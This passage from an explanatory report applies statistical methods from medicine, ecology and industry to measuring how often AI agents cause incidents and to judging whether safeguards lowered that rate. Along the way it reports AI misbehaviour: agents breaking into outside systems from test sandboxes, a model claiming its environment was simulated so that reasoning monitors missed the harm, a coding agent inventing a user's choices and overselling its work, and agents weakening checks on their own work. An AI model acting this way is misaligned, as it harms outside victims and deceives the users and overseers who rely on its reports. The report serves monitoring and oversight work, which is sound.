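| Method | Harmful events found | Per 100 records |
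|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0.5 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 4.4 |
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 44.5 |

The trigger tool found almost 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did, and about a third of patients had suffered at least one. The ratio may differ elsewhere, since the study covered only three hospitals. The tool also counts temporary and unavoidable injuries, which staff may see no reason to report. But even a much smaller gap would make voluntary reports too incomplete to measure a rate.

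Anthropic's wide scan had a similar design, with web addresses as triggers and Claude as the reviewer. But harm is more common in hospitals, so a hospital can read 20 randomly chosen records a month and expect to find several injuries. An AI developer that read 20 random transcripts a month would probably never see a break-in, so it has to search far more transcripts and have machines do most of the reading.

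If a hospital replaced voluntary reports with the trigger tool, its recorded harm would rise sharply even if its care stayed the same. Those who look harder find more, which epidemiologists call surveillance bias. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined it in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*. They studied blood clots after surgery, many of which cause no symptoms and show up only on a scan. Doctors found clots in 5.0 of every 1,000 patients in the quarter of American hospitals that scanned least, compared with 13.5 in the quarter that scanned most. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might therefore have picked one that rarely scanned.

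The same problem arises when some AI companies search harder than others. A ranking by disclosed incidents would put Anthropic, which has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, below a company that has never searched. Changes in search effort also distort comparisons of one company over time. Any rise in Anthropic's recorded incidents between spring and autumn 2026 would mostly reflect the searches it began in July.

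One check is to compare the incident count with an outcome that doesn't depend on how hard anyone searches. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) compares diagnoses with deaths. By 2011, after years of widespread screening, South Korean doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, but deaths from the disease had barely changed. The extra diagnoses therefore came mainly from screening. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to deaths is the number of incidents that victims discover for themselves. This check is weak so far, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

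### Correcting for an imperfect detector

When a developer has to change its detector, it can correct for the difference if it knows how often each version makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 3% of transcripts. Its sensitivity is 0.80, so it flags 80% of true incidents, and its specificity is 0.98, so it leaves 98% of harmless transcripts unflagged. The flags are a mixture of real incidents and false alarms:

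flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The developer knows everything here except the true rate, so it can solve for it:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

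= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 = 1.28%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, for doctors who wanted to know how common a disease was. It works whenever the detector is better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

Now suppose engineers improve the classifier so that its specificity rises to 0.99. The agents behave exactly as before.

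| Per 100,000 transcripts | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| True incidents flagged | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| False alarms | 1,974 | 987 |
| All flags | 3,000 | 2,013 |
| Flagged share | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Corrected rate | 1.28% | 1.28% |

The flagged share falls by a third because the classifier raises half as many false alarms. If the developer reported flags as incidents, it would announce an improvement that never happened. Putting the new flagged share into the formula with the old specificity of 0.98 would be even worse, because the estimated rate would drop from 1.28% to less than 0.02%.

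The formula is also unreliable when incidents are rare. In the sandbox example from the beginning, 4 in 10,000 runs contain an incident. With a specificity of 0.98, about 98% of the flags would be false alarms, so the estimate depends almost entirely on knowing the specificity precisely. If the developer uses 0.980 but the true specificity is 0.979, the formula gives about 17 incidents per 10,000 runs, about four times the true rate. If the true specificity is 0.981, the formula gives a negative rate.

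The solution for rare incidents is to have people check every flag. If they reliably throw out the false alarms, the specificity of the whole process is close to one, and the formula becomes much simpler:

true rate = confirmed share / sensitivity

In the table, people would confirm 1,026 of the flags in 100,000 transcripts, or 1.03%. Dividing by 0.80 gives 1.28% again.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the developer has to find incidents that its detector missed. Staff can read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The table has 256 incidents among 97,000 unflagged transcripts, so they would need to read about 3,800 to find ten. At the sandbox rate of 4 per 10,000, they would need to read more than 120,000. The developer can instead stage incidents and see how many the detector catches, but staged incidents may be easier to detect than real ones.

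Anthropic tested several of its monitors on incidents it already knew about. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three of the July incidents, and those that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Search Engine Journal reports that newer safeguards blocked every one of the milder cases in a similar test. These results are encouraging but probably overstate the monitors' sensitivity. The tests covered only incidents that some search had found, so they left out any that are hard to find.

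Another of Anthropic's tests shows that sensitivity depends on the model being monitored as well as on the monitor. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic has found less of this kind of biased reasoning in its newer models. If a newer model broke into outside systems just as often but didn't write such claims, the same monitors might catch more of its break-ins, and the recorded rate would go up. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity again for each new model, even if the monitors stay the same.

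### When a language model is the judge

Researchers have adapted these corrections for language models, which increasingly do the reading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses Rogan and Gladen's formula and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled. Its margin of error covers the uncertainty in both that sample and the cases the model judged. It also gives a method for deciding how many labelled examples of each kind to collect.

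Without correction, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 overcounts incidents when the true rate is below about 9% and undercounts them when it is above. The uncorrected figure will therefore usually be too high for the rare failures that matter most to a developer. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones. The Mythos 5 case gives reason to doubt this.

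Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) avoid this assumption in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The developer lets the model judge every transcript and has people label a random sample from the same period. It then uses the sample to correct the total:

estimated rate = share the judge flags overall + (share people confirm in the sample − share the judge flags in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of 100,000 transcripts. Staff read a random sample of 2,000 of them and find 28 real incidents, or 1.4%. The judge flagged 64 of the same 2,000, or 3.2%, so it overcounts by 1.8 percentage points in the sample. Subtracting that from 3.0% gives an estimated rate of 1.2%. The method works whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the human labels are right. But staff must label a fresh sample in every period, and if the rate were 4 per 10,000, a sample of 2,000 would probably contain no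 more than one incident.

A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions is one of the few attempts to measure misbehaviour in ordinary use. The sessions came from a public dataset and the researchers' own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. While the researchers were refining the rubric, another model argued as strongly as it could against every flag for severe misbehaviour.

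One of the behaviours was overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions. In one example, an agent asked the user questions through a broken tool, which returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them as decisions for other agents to follow and presented them to the user as settled.

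The formula shows how much the 1.8% depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge caught 80% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true share would be about 1.0%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the true share would be about 2.1%. The researchers focused most on avoiding false alarms, and they called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. They also had difficulty catching agents that misled users by omission. The study may therefore have missed more severe cases than it wrongly included.

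The researchers warn against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Severe cases of a related behaviour, agents weakening the checks on their own work, occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions, but nearly half came from one user. That user's instructions contained explicit rules on code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. If one model had handled most of that user's work, it would have looked far worse than the others. A developer comparing two periods could be misled in the same way if a few heavy users arrive or leave. The researchers conclude that a fair comparison would require giving different agents the same tasks.

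### Estimating what every search missed

If a developer runs two separate searches, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 60% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish in the lake.

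Suppose one search finds 30 incidents and another finds 20, and 12 incidents appear in both. The first search found 12 of the second search's 20, so it probably finds about 60% of all incidents. The 30 incidents it found would then be 60% of the total:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search / found by both = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different incidents, so an estimated 12 remain undiscovered.

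This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the incidents one search finds are no more likely than the rest to turn up in the second. In practice, some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 incidents are obvious and each search finds 80% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and each search finds only 10%. Each search then finds about 45 incidents, and 32 or 33 appear in both. The formula gives an estimated total of about 62, which is about 38 too low. Because both searches find mostly the obvious incidents, their large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

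The formula's estimate that Anthropic missed no severe incidents is unreliable because the company's wide scan was not independent of its earlier findings. Anthropic knew of four severe incidents before the scan, and the scan found the same four, so the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4. But Anthropic designed the scan after studying those four, and AI did much of the reading both times. If a model's reasoning leads one AI reader to classify harmful actions as harmless, another may well make the same mistake.

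The formula can also overestimate the total. If one search covers only hacking tests and the other covers mostly office work, they will have few incidents in common, and the estimate will be far too high. Both searches therefore have to cover the same runs and use the same definition of an incident.

Searches that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. A developer could have a model read the transcripts while a separate team checks the network logs for unexpected connections, since the logs record traffic regardless of what the agent writes about it. Even then, both searches might miss a short, quiet break-in. The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the searches are likely to miss the same incidents.

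### Rescoring old transcripts

A developer that has kept its transcripts can run a new detector over the old period instead of comparing the new detector's results with the old one's. In the earlier example, the old classifier flagged 3.0% of transcripts in the first quarter and the improved one flagged 2.0% in the second. If the improved classifier also flags 2.0% of the first quarter's transcripts, the apparent fall came entirely from the change of classifier.

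Anthropic has searched old records this way for another purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

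Stored transcripts let Anthropic look for a problem long after its filters should have caught it. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms, but not how many harmful chats Claude Sonnet 5 missed. To estimate that number, staff would also have to read a random sample of the chats the model did not flag.

Rescoring has limits even with complete transcripts. If the developer has installed a monitor that stops agents mid-run, the new transcripts will show attempted break-ins where the old transcripts show completed ones. The developer would have to count attempts in both periods, or it would mistake the monitor's blocking for an improvement in the agents' behaviour. If the new detector relies on network logs that nobody saved in the first quarter, it can't search that quarter properly.

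Often the developer isn't allowed to keep the transcripts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, although it allows longer storage for statistical research with suitable safeguards. Some business customers also have agreements that prevent the developer from storing their conversations, so it can't rescore them.

Partial deletion can bias a comparison as well as reduce the data available for it. Under terms it announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train on their data, but usually for 30 days if they refuse. After a year, the surviving chats would come mostly from people who had agreed. If those people use Claude for different tasks, rescoring their chats would give a misleading baseline for everyone else. The developer could avoid this by comparing only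 people who had agreed in both periods.

Internal runs are easier to keep because they usually contain no customer data. But incident transcripts can contain personal data that an agent took from its victims. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The victims may reasonably want Anthropic to delete such data, but developers most need these transcripts to test new detectors. A developer can remove the personal details and keep the record of what the agent did, as long as it checks that the detector still recognises the incident in the edited transcript.

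If a developer must delete its transcripts, it has to compare the two detectors before it retires the old one, while it still has transcripts that both can read. Suppose it runs both on the same transcripts for four weeks, and the old detector leads to 200 confirmed incidents and the new one to 260. The developer can then multiply its old baseline by 1.3 to make it comparable with later figures. This factor is reliable only if incidents in the earlier period were about as hard to detect as those in the four weeks.

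## How many incidents a baseline needs

Even if a developer found every incident and divided by the right exposure, its incident rate would still vary by chance. Agents that escape four times in one quarter may escape twice or seven times in the next, even if their chance of escaping hasn't changed. A baseline needs enough incidents that the developer can tell a real improvement from this variation.

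### How far a count can drift

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If the average number of incidents per period is m, the chance of getting exactly k is:

probability of k incidents = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. For an average of four per quarter, the formula gives:

| Incidents in the quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
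|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 7% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

Nearly a quarter of all quarters will have two incidents or fewer, which a hopeful manager could take for a halving.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to injuries on construction sites and gives three assumptions behind it: each hour of work either has an incident or doesn't, the probability is the same in every hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the others. For an AI developer, the unit would be a run rather than an hour.

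The first assumption holds if the developer counts affected runs. The second is false, since a 30-hour hacking test is riskier than a short edit to a document, but this matters little. The total number of rare, independent events roughly follows a Poisson distribution even if their probabilities differ, as long as the mix of runs stays the same. The third assumption, independence, causes the most problems.

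A developer knows only its count, so it has to use the model to estimate the true average from that count. Suppose it observed four incidents. Four or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 1.1, and four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 10.2. These two averages are the ends of the 95% interval, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere within a ninefold range.

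| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 40 | 28.6 to 54.5 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. Even if the three were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

These are exact intervals, which any statistics package can calculate. Hallowell and colleagues use a simpler formula, the Wilson interval, and describe it as accurate to within 1%. That is roughly true for counts of 100 or more. But for a single incident, their lower limit is 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the exact method. AI developers have so few severe incidents that they should use exact intervals.

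### When the count is zero

A count of zero doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each run has a probability p of an incident, the chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without an incident, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

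If Anthropic searched another 141,006 comparable runs and found no incidents, it could put the new rate below 3/141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000. That equals the rate from its July search, so even this result would barely distinguish the new rate from the old one. To show that the rate was below a tenth of the July figure, Anthropic would need to search about 1.4 million runs and find no incidents. It would need still more runs if its search missed some incidents. With a search that finds 72% of them, the upper limit after finding none in 141,006 runs is 3.0 per 100,000.

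Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover somewhat less than 300 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower.

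### Comparing two periods

The comparison a developer would most like to make is four incidents before a process change and none after it. Suppose that the change did nothing and that exposure was the same in both periods. Each of the four incidents was then equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. The chance that all four fell in the first is:

(1/2)^4 = 1/16, or about 6%

If the developer did twice as many runs in the second period, each incident had only a one-in-three chance of falling in the first. The probability drops to (1/3)^4 = 1/81, or about 1%. In general, for N incidents before and none after:

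probability = (baseline exposure / total exposure)^N

These probabilities are one-sided, meaning they cover only a fall in the rate. A developer that would also have taken notice of a rise should double the 1/16 to 1/8. The 1/16 is the chance of a result this good if the change did nothing, not the chance that the change did nothing.

If some incidents happen after the change, the developer adds up the probabilities of having that many incidents or fewer. With four incidents before and two after, there are six coin tosses and 64 equally likely sequences. Two or fewer incidents fall in the second period in 22 of those sequences, so the probability is 22/64, or 34%.

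| Before | After | Later exposure | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Same | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | Double | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | Same | 34% |
| 10 | 5 | Same | 15% |
| 40 | 20 | Same | 0.7% |

The last two rows could describe the same agents. In the earlier sandbox example, agents escaped 40 times in the first quarter, but only ten escapes reached the incident register. If the true number then halves to 20, the registered count falls from ten to five. The ratio is right, but a drop from ten to five could easily be luck. Missing a steady share of incidents makes a comparison less precise without biasing it.

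### How many incidents it takes to see a halving

Before it starts, a developer can work out whether its baseline will be large enough. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change that really happened, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of incidents needed in the baseline period is approximately:

baseline incidents = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/(k × r)) / (ln r)²

Here r is the later rate divided by the baseline rate, and k is the later exposure divided by the baseline exposure. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a halving at equal exposure, r is 0.5 and k is 1:

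7.84 × 3 / 0.48 = 49

A developer needs about 50 incidents in its baseline period to have a good chance of confirming that it has halved the rate. It needs many more to confirm a smaller improvement.

| True fall in the rate | Baseline incidents needed at equal exposure |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 20 |
| 50% | About 50 |
| 25% | About 220 |
| 10% | About 1,500 |

At the rate it found in July, Anthropic would need about 2.4 million comparable runs to find 50 incidents, nearly 17 times as many as it searched. The developer in the sandbox example would need 125,000 runs if its register recorded every escape, and 500,000 if it recorded only a quarter of them.

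Doing more runs after the change reduces the number of baseline incidents needed, but only up to a point. If the developer does twice as many runs after the change as before, it needs about 33 baseline incidents to detect a halving of the incident rate. With unlimited later runs, it would still need about 16, because only the later rate would be known exactly. A developer with four baseline incidents therefore can't make up the shortfall by collecting more data afterwards.

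### Many incidents from one fault

All these calculations assume that incidents are independent. Anthropic's four incidents were not independent, because they all came from one partner's misconfigured tests, and one incident accounted for four of the seven runs.

When incidents come in clusters, the effective number, meaning the number of independent incidents that would carry the same information, is smaller than the count. A simple estimate is:

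effective number = (total incidents)² / sum of the squared cluster sizes

Anthropic's seven runs fall into clusters of 4, 1, 1 and 1, so the effective number is 7² / (16 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 49/19, or about 2.6. If the shared misconfiguration makes all seven a single cluster, the effective number is 49/49 = 1. By the same formula, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face count as one.

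This undermines the earlier comparison of four incidents with none. If one fault produced all four, the developer had one fault before the change and none after, and the probability of that happening by chance is 1/2 rather than 1/16. The comparison would then provide almost no evidence about whether its agents or safeguards had improved.

A developer that finds and repairs the fault has direct evidence that the repair helps, even without a statistical test. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is very plausible, since an agent can't attack the internet from a machine with no connection. But the repair prevents incidents of only one kind, and the baseline is supposed to cover every kind, including those caused by faults that nobody has found.

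A developer often doesn't know which incidents share a cause, but it can look for clustering by comparing the variance of its weekly counts with their average. For Poisson counts, the two are about equal. If the counts over ten weeks are 0, 1, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2, 0, 9 and 0, the average is 2 and the variance is 12.2, about six times as large. The 20 incidents then provide about as much information as 20/6, or about three, independent ones. To detect a halving of its incident rate, this developer would need around 300 baseline incidents instead of 50.

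Incident counts in computer security generally seem to vary more than a simple Poisson model predicts. *Measuring Incident Duration*, an analysis of incident statistics, reports a Cyentia Institute finding that the frequency of security breaches follows a Poisson lognormal distribution, which is a Poisson distribution whose average itself varies.

### Two metrics that proved too noisy

Other industries have relied for decades on safety figures that mostly reflected chance. In the United States, construction companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to choose contractors, judge managers and track the effect of safety programmes. TRIR is the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time employees) that are serious enough to require, for example, days off work or medical treatment beyond first aid.

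Hallowell and colleagues obtained 15 years of monthly data from ten companies on injuries, deaths and hours worked. They fitted statistical models to each company's record and used simulations to test how well its past rate predicted its future one. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in total recordable incident rate (TRIR) was random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate predicted much.

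They also compare two invented companies. One has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and the other has 24 in six million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 13% of the time. To report a TRIR of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or around 1,500 injuries.

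The paper's total of 3.26 trillion hours is presumably a mistake, since it would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. The paper also reports no association between TRIR and deaths, and takes this as evidence against Heinrich's triangle. But deaths are much rarer than injuries, and both figures are so noisy that the analysis could miss a real link. The main conclusion is more reliable because it follows from the small counts alone.

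Hallowell and colleagues also point out that most companies drastically change their management approaches, safety programmes and even business models over a period long enough to yield a precise rate, so a shift in the rate can't be credited to any one of these changes. This matters a great deal for AI because developers replace their models every few months.

The second example comes from software operations, where companies track how long they take to fix an outage. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021) uses incident records from three unnamed companies to test whether the average time to repair can reveal an improvement. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the totals as 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, of which 173, 103 and 609 happened in 2019.

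Davidovič repeatedly drew two random samples of incidents from each company's data, shortened every incident in one sample by 10% to simulate a product that always worked, and compared the average repair times. According to figures quoted in FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, the average got worse despite this reduction in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The third company's percentage was lowest because it had the most incidents. Averages also often appeared to improve when he had changed nothing.

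Repair times are noisy because a few very long incidents dominate the average. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, simulated a 10% improvement using public incident reports and found that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to detecting it reliably. *Measuring Incident Duration* tested the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extremes, on simulated incidents. A 10% cut in duration was statistically significant in only 8% of trials with 100 incidents per period, and in 96% with 4,000. But 100 per period were enough to detect a halving of duration in 98% of trials.

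These results concern durations, so they apply to discovery delay, one of the candidate quality indicators. A developer that discovers a dozen incidents a year, some after two days and some after 100, won't be able to tell from the average delay whether its monitoring got slightly faster. The results don't directly limit what a developer can learn from an incident rate.

### Charting the runs between incidents

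A comparison of two periods uses the data only once, at the end, while a control chart, a tool from manufacturing, lets a developer follow the figures as they come in. It usually plots the count for each period, with a centre line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Points inside the limits are consistent with chance, and a point outside them suggests that something has changed.

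For Poisson counts, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. If the average is four incidents a quarter, a control chart with limits three standard deviations from the average has an upper limit of 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 and a lower limit of 4 − 3 × 2 = −2. No quarter can have fewer than zero incidents, so no count can fall below that lower limit and signal an improvement. The lower limit is above zero only if the average is above nine incidents per period.

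For rarer incidents, a developer can instead plot the number of runs between one incident and the next. If the rate is constant, the chance that a gap exceeds x runs is:

e^(−x / average gap)

The chance of a gap at least three times the average is 5%, which is another form of the rule of three. But a developer that checks every gap against a 5% limit will soon get a false alarm. Lowering the chance to 0.135%, the equivalent of three standard deviations, raises the upper limit to 6.6 times the average gap.

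The chart below covers eight incidents before a process change and three after it. The baseline gaps add up to 200,000 runs, so the average gap is 25,000 runs and the upper limit is about 165,000. Each block represents roughly 10,000 runs.

| Incident | Runs since the previous one | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,000 | ■■■ |
| 2 | 8,000 | ■ |
| 3 | 44,000 | ■■■■ |
| 4 | 12,000 | ■ |
| 5 | 5,000 | ■ |
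| 6 | 50,000 | ■■■■■ |
| 7 | 19,000 | ■■ |
| 8 | 31,000 | ■■■ |
| *Process change* | | |
| 9 | 61,000 | ■■■■■■ |
| 10 | 38,000 | ■■■■ |
| 11 | 172,000 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ (above the limit) |

The gap before incident 9 is longer than any in the baseline, but it is well within the limit. The first signal comes during the gap before incident 11, as soon as the developer has done 165,000 runs without an incident. There is also a lower limit of about 34 runs. Two incidents closer together than that would suggest the rate had risen or the incidents shared a cause.

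The limits are only as reliable as the baseline used to set them. If the average of 25,000 runs between incidents were exact, the chance of a gap of at least 172,000 runs would be 0.1%. Because the average comes from only eight incidents, the chance is (200,000 / 372,000)^8, or 0.7%, which is still small but seven times as large.

Charts of the gaps between incidents are best at detecting large changes, and smaller changes still take many incidents to detect. If the true rate halves, each gap has less than a 4% chance of crossing the chart's limit, so the developer would wait for about 27 incidents on average before one did. If the rate falls by 90%, each gap has about an even chance of crossing it, so a signal usually comes within the first two gaps.

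A control chart can also show whether the process was stable enough to have a baseline. *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, charts how long incidents at the internet company Cloudflare lasted. Most were short, but the outage of 18 November 2025 lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes, and several points fell outside the limits. Standard limits suit roughly symmetrical data, and durations with a long tail will sometimes cross them even if nothing changes, so the post may go too far in concluding that an average of such durations has no predictive power. Still, a developer whose baseline gaps cross their limits should look for the reason before comparing them with anything.

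### Pooling, waiting or using an indicator

A developer with too few severe incidents can pool them with milder ones. In the earlier example of severity grades, only two of the 40 incidents were at the highest grade. A count of two has an interval from 0.2 to 7.2, whereas 40 incidents are nearly enough to detect a halving. Pooling makes sense if the grades share a cause and the process change should affect them all. For example, every incident might begin with an agent reaching a system it has no permission to use, and the damage that follows might depend on luck. Pooling is misleading if most of the mild incidents are of another kind, like the file-handling mistakes described earlier. A developer should decide to pool before it sees the later figures, and should keep publishing the count for each grade.

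A developer can also lengthen the baseline. Waiting longer works only while models and practices stay much the same, which at an AI company may be one or two quarters. Extending the baseline backwards is often better, because a developer with stored transcripts can search an earlier period without delaying the process change. Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, was found this way in August. The larger count is useful only if the older runs come from similar models and tasks, since otherwise it includes incidents from a different process.

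If neither gets the developer to about 16 independent incidents, it is unlikely to be able to confirm a halving however long it waits afterwards, and it should base its comparison on a more frequent quality indicator. Controlled simulations can provide one quickly. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, about 15 runs of each model would be enough to detect the difference between Mythos 5's 80% rate and the newer models' 30% with 80% power. Detecting a halving of real break-ins would take millions of ordinary runs. The developer would still have to track separately how often its environments give agents an opportunity to cause an incident.

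## Showing that the change caused the improvement

A developer that collects enough independent incidents can show that its incident rate fell, but it still has to show that its new practices caused the fall. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those practices from the effects of the many other things that change at an AI company around the same time.

### Why a better quarter tends to follow a bad one

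Developers usually act after something has gone wrong, and that alone makes the next period look better. Suppose a developer has 100 equally careful teams that average four incidents each per quarter. By the Poisson formula, about 11 of the teams will have seven or more incidents in a given quarter through bad luck, and those 11 will average 7.8. If their managers then give them a new monitor that has no effect, the 11 teams will average four incidents again the next quarter, and the monitor will appear to have cut incidents by almost half.

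This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does. Road engineers have studied it for decades, because they install signals and barriers at the junctions with the worst recent crash records. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian engineer, explained how to correct for it in *Observational Before–After Studies in Road Safety* (1997). His remedy, the empirical Bayes method, replaces the alarming count with an estimate of what the site would have had next anyway. The estimate lies between the site's own count and the average of similar sites:

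expected count = w × group average + (1 − w) × own count

w = group average / (group average + variance of the true averages)

The variance of the true averages measures how much the sites really differ. Chance alone gives Poisson counts a variance equal to their average, so any variance above that comes from real differences between sites. If a developer's teams average four incidents and the variance of their counts is six, the true averages have a variance of about two. The weight w is then 4/6, or two thirds.

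A team with ten incidents therefore has an expected count of 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6. If it has five incidents after a process change, the plain comparison shows a fall of 50%, but the fall from the expected six is only 17%. In the first example the teams didn't differ, so w is one, and a team's high count in one quarter doesn't help predict its count in the next.

The method needs a group of similar units, such as teams, testing partners or types of environment. A company that treats itself as a single unit has no such group, but it can at least leave the quarter that prompted the change out of its baseline and use earlier ones. This baseline errs slightly on the low side, because the earlier quarters were not bad enough to prompt a change.

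### Trends, new models and simultaneous changes

Incidents may also have been getting rarer before the change. If the rate falls by one each month, from 20 incidents per 100,000 runs to 5, it averages 16.5 over the first eight months and 8.5 over the last eight. Any change the developer made at the midpoint will seem to have roughly halved the rate, even if the decline would have continued without it.

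Safety scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the change being studied. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. A model graded the answers from 1 (best) to 10. Most earlier models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and the two newest, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The decline was uneven, since Mythos 5 scored about 4 after Mythos Preview had scored 2.4. The scores improved even though Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents. If it had run a campaign against biased reasoning in the spring, it could have credited the campaign with an improvement that other changes in training produced.

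New models make it especially hard for AI developers to tell what caused an improvement. If a company installs a new monitor in the month it switches models, either change could have lowered the incident rate. A more capable model may also create new risks that hide a real benefit of the monitor. Medical researchers have a milder version of this problem, because their patients change. *Impact of a Multimodal Infection Control Intervention on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* compares intensive-care patients before and after a set of infection controls. The later patients were sicker, and the share of catheters that doctors inserted through a peripheral vein had risen from 16% to 26%.

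Developers also make several changes at once. Anthropic overhauled its training environments in the spring, then added new monitoring, sandboxes and partner rules after the July incidents. If break-ins stop, the incident rate will at most be evidence that these changes worked as a group. It won't show which measures worked, or which ones slow researchers down for no benefit.

### Two hospital programmes, each studied twice

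Researchers have evaluated two well-known medical safety programmes in more than one place, which makes them a good test of how far to trust a before-and-after comparison.

The first is a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients from before hospitals introduced it with 3,955 from afterwards. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made the same before-and-after comparison for more than 200,000 procedures, after the province told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

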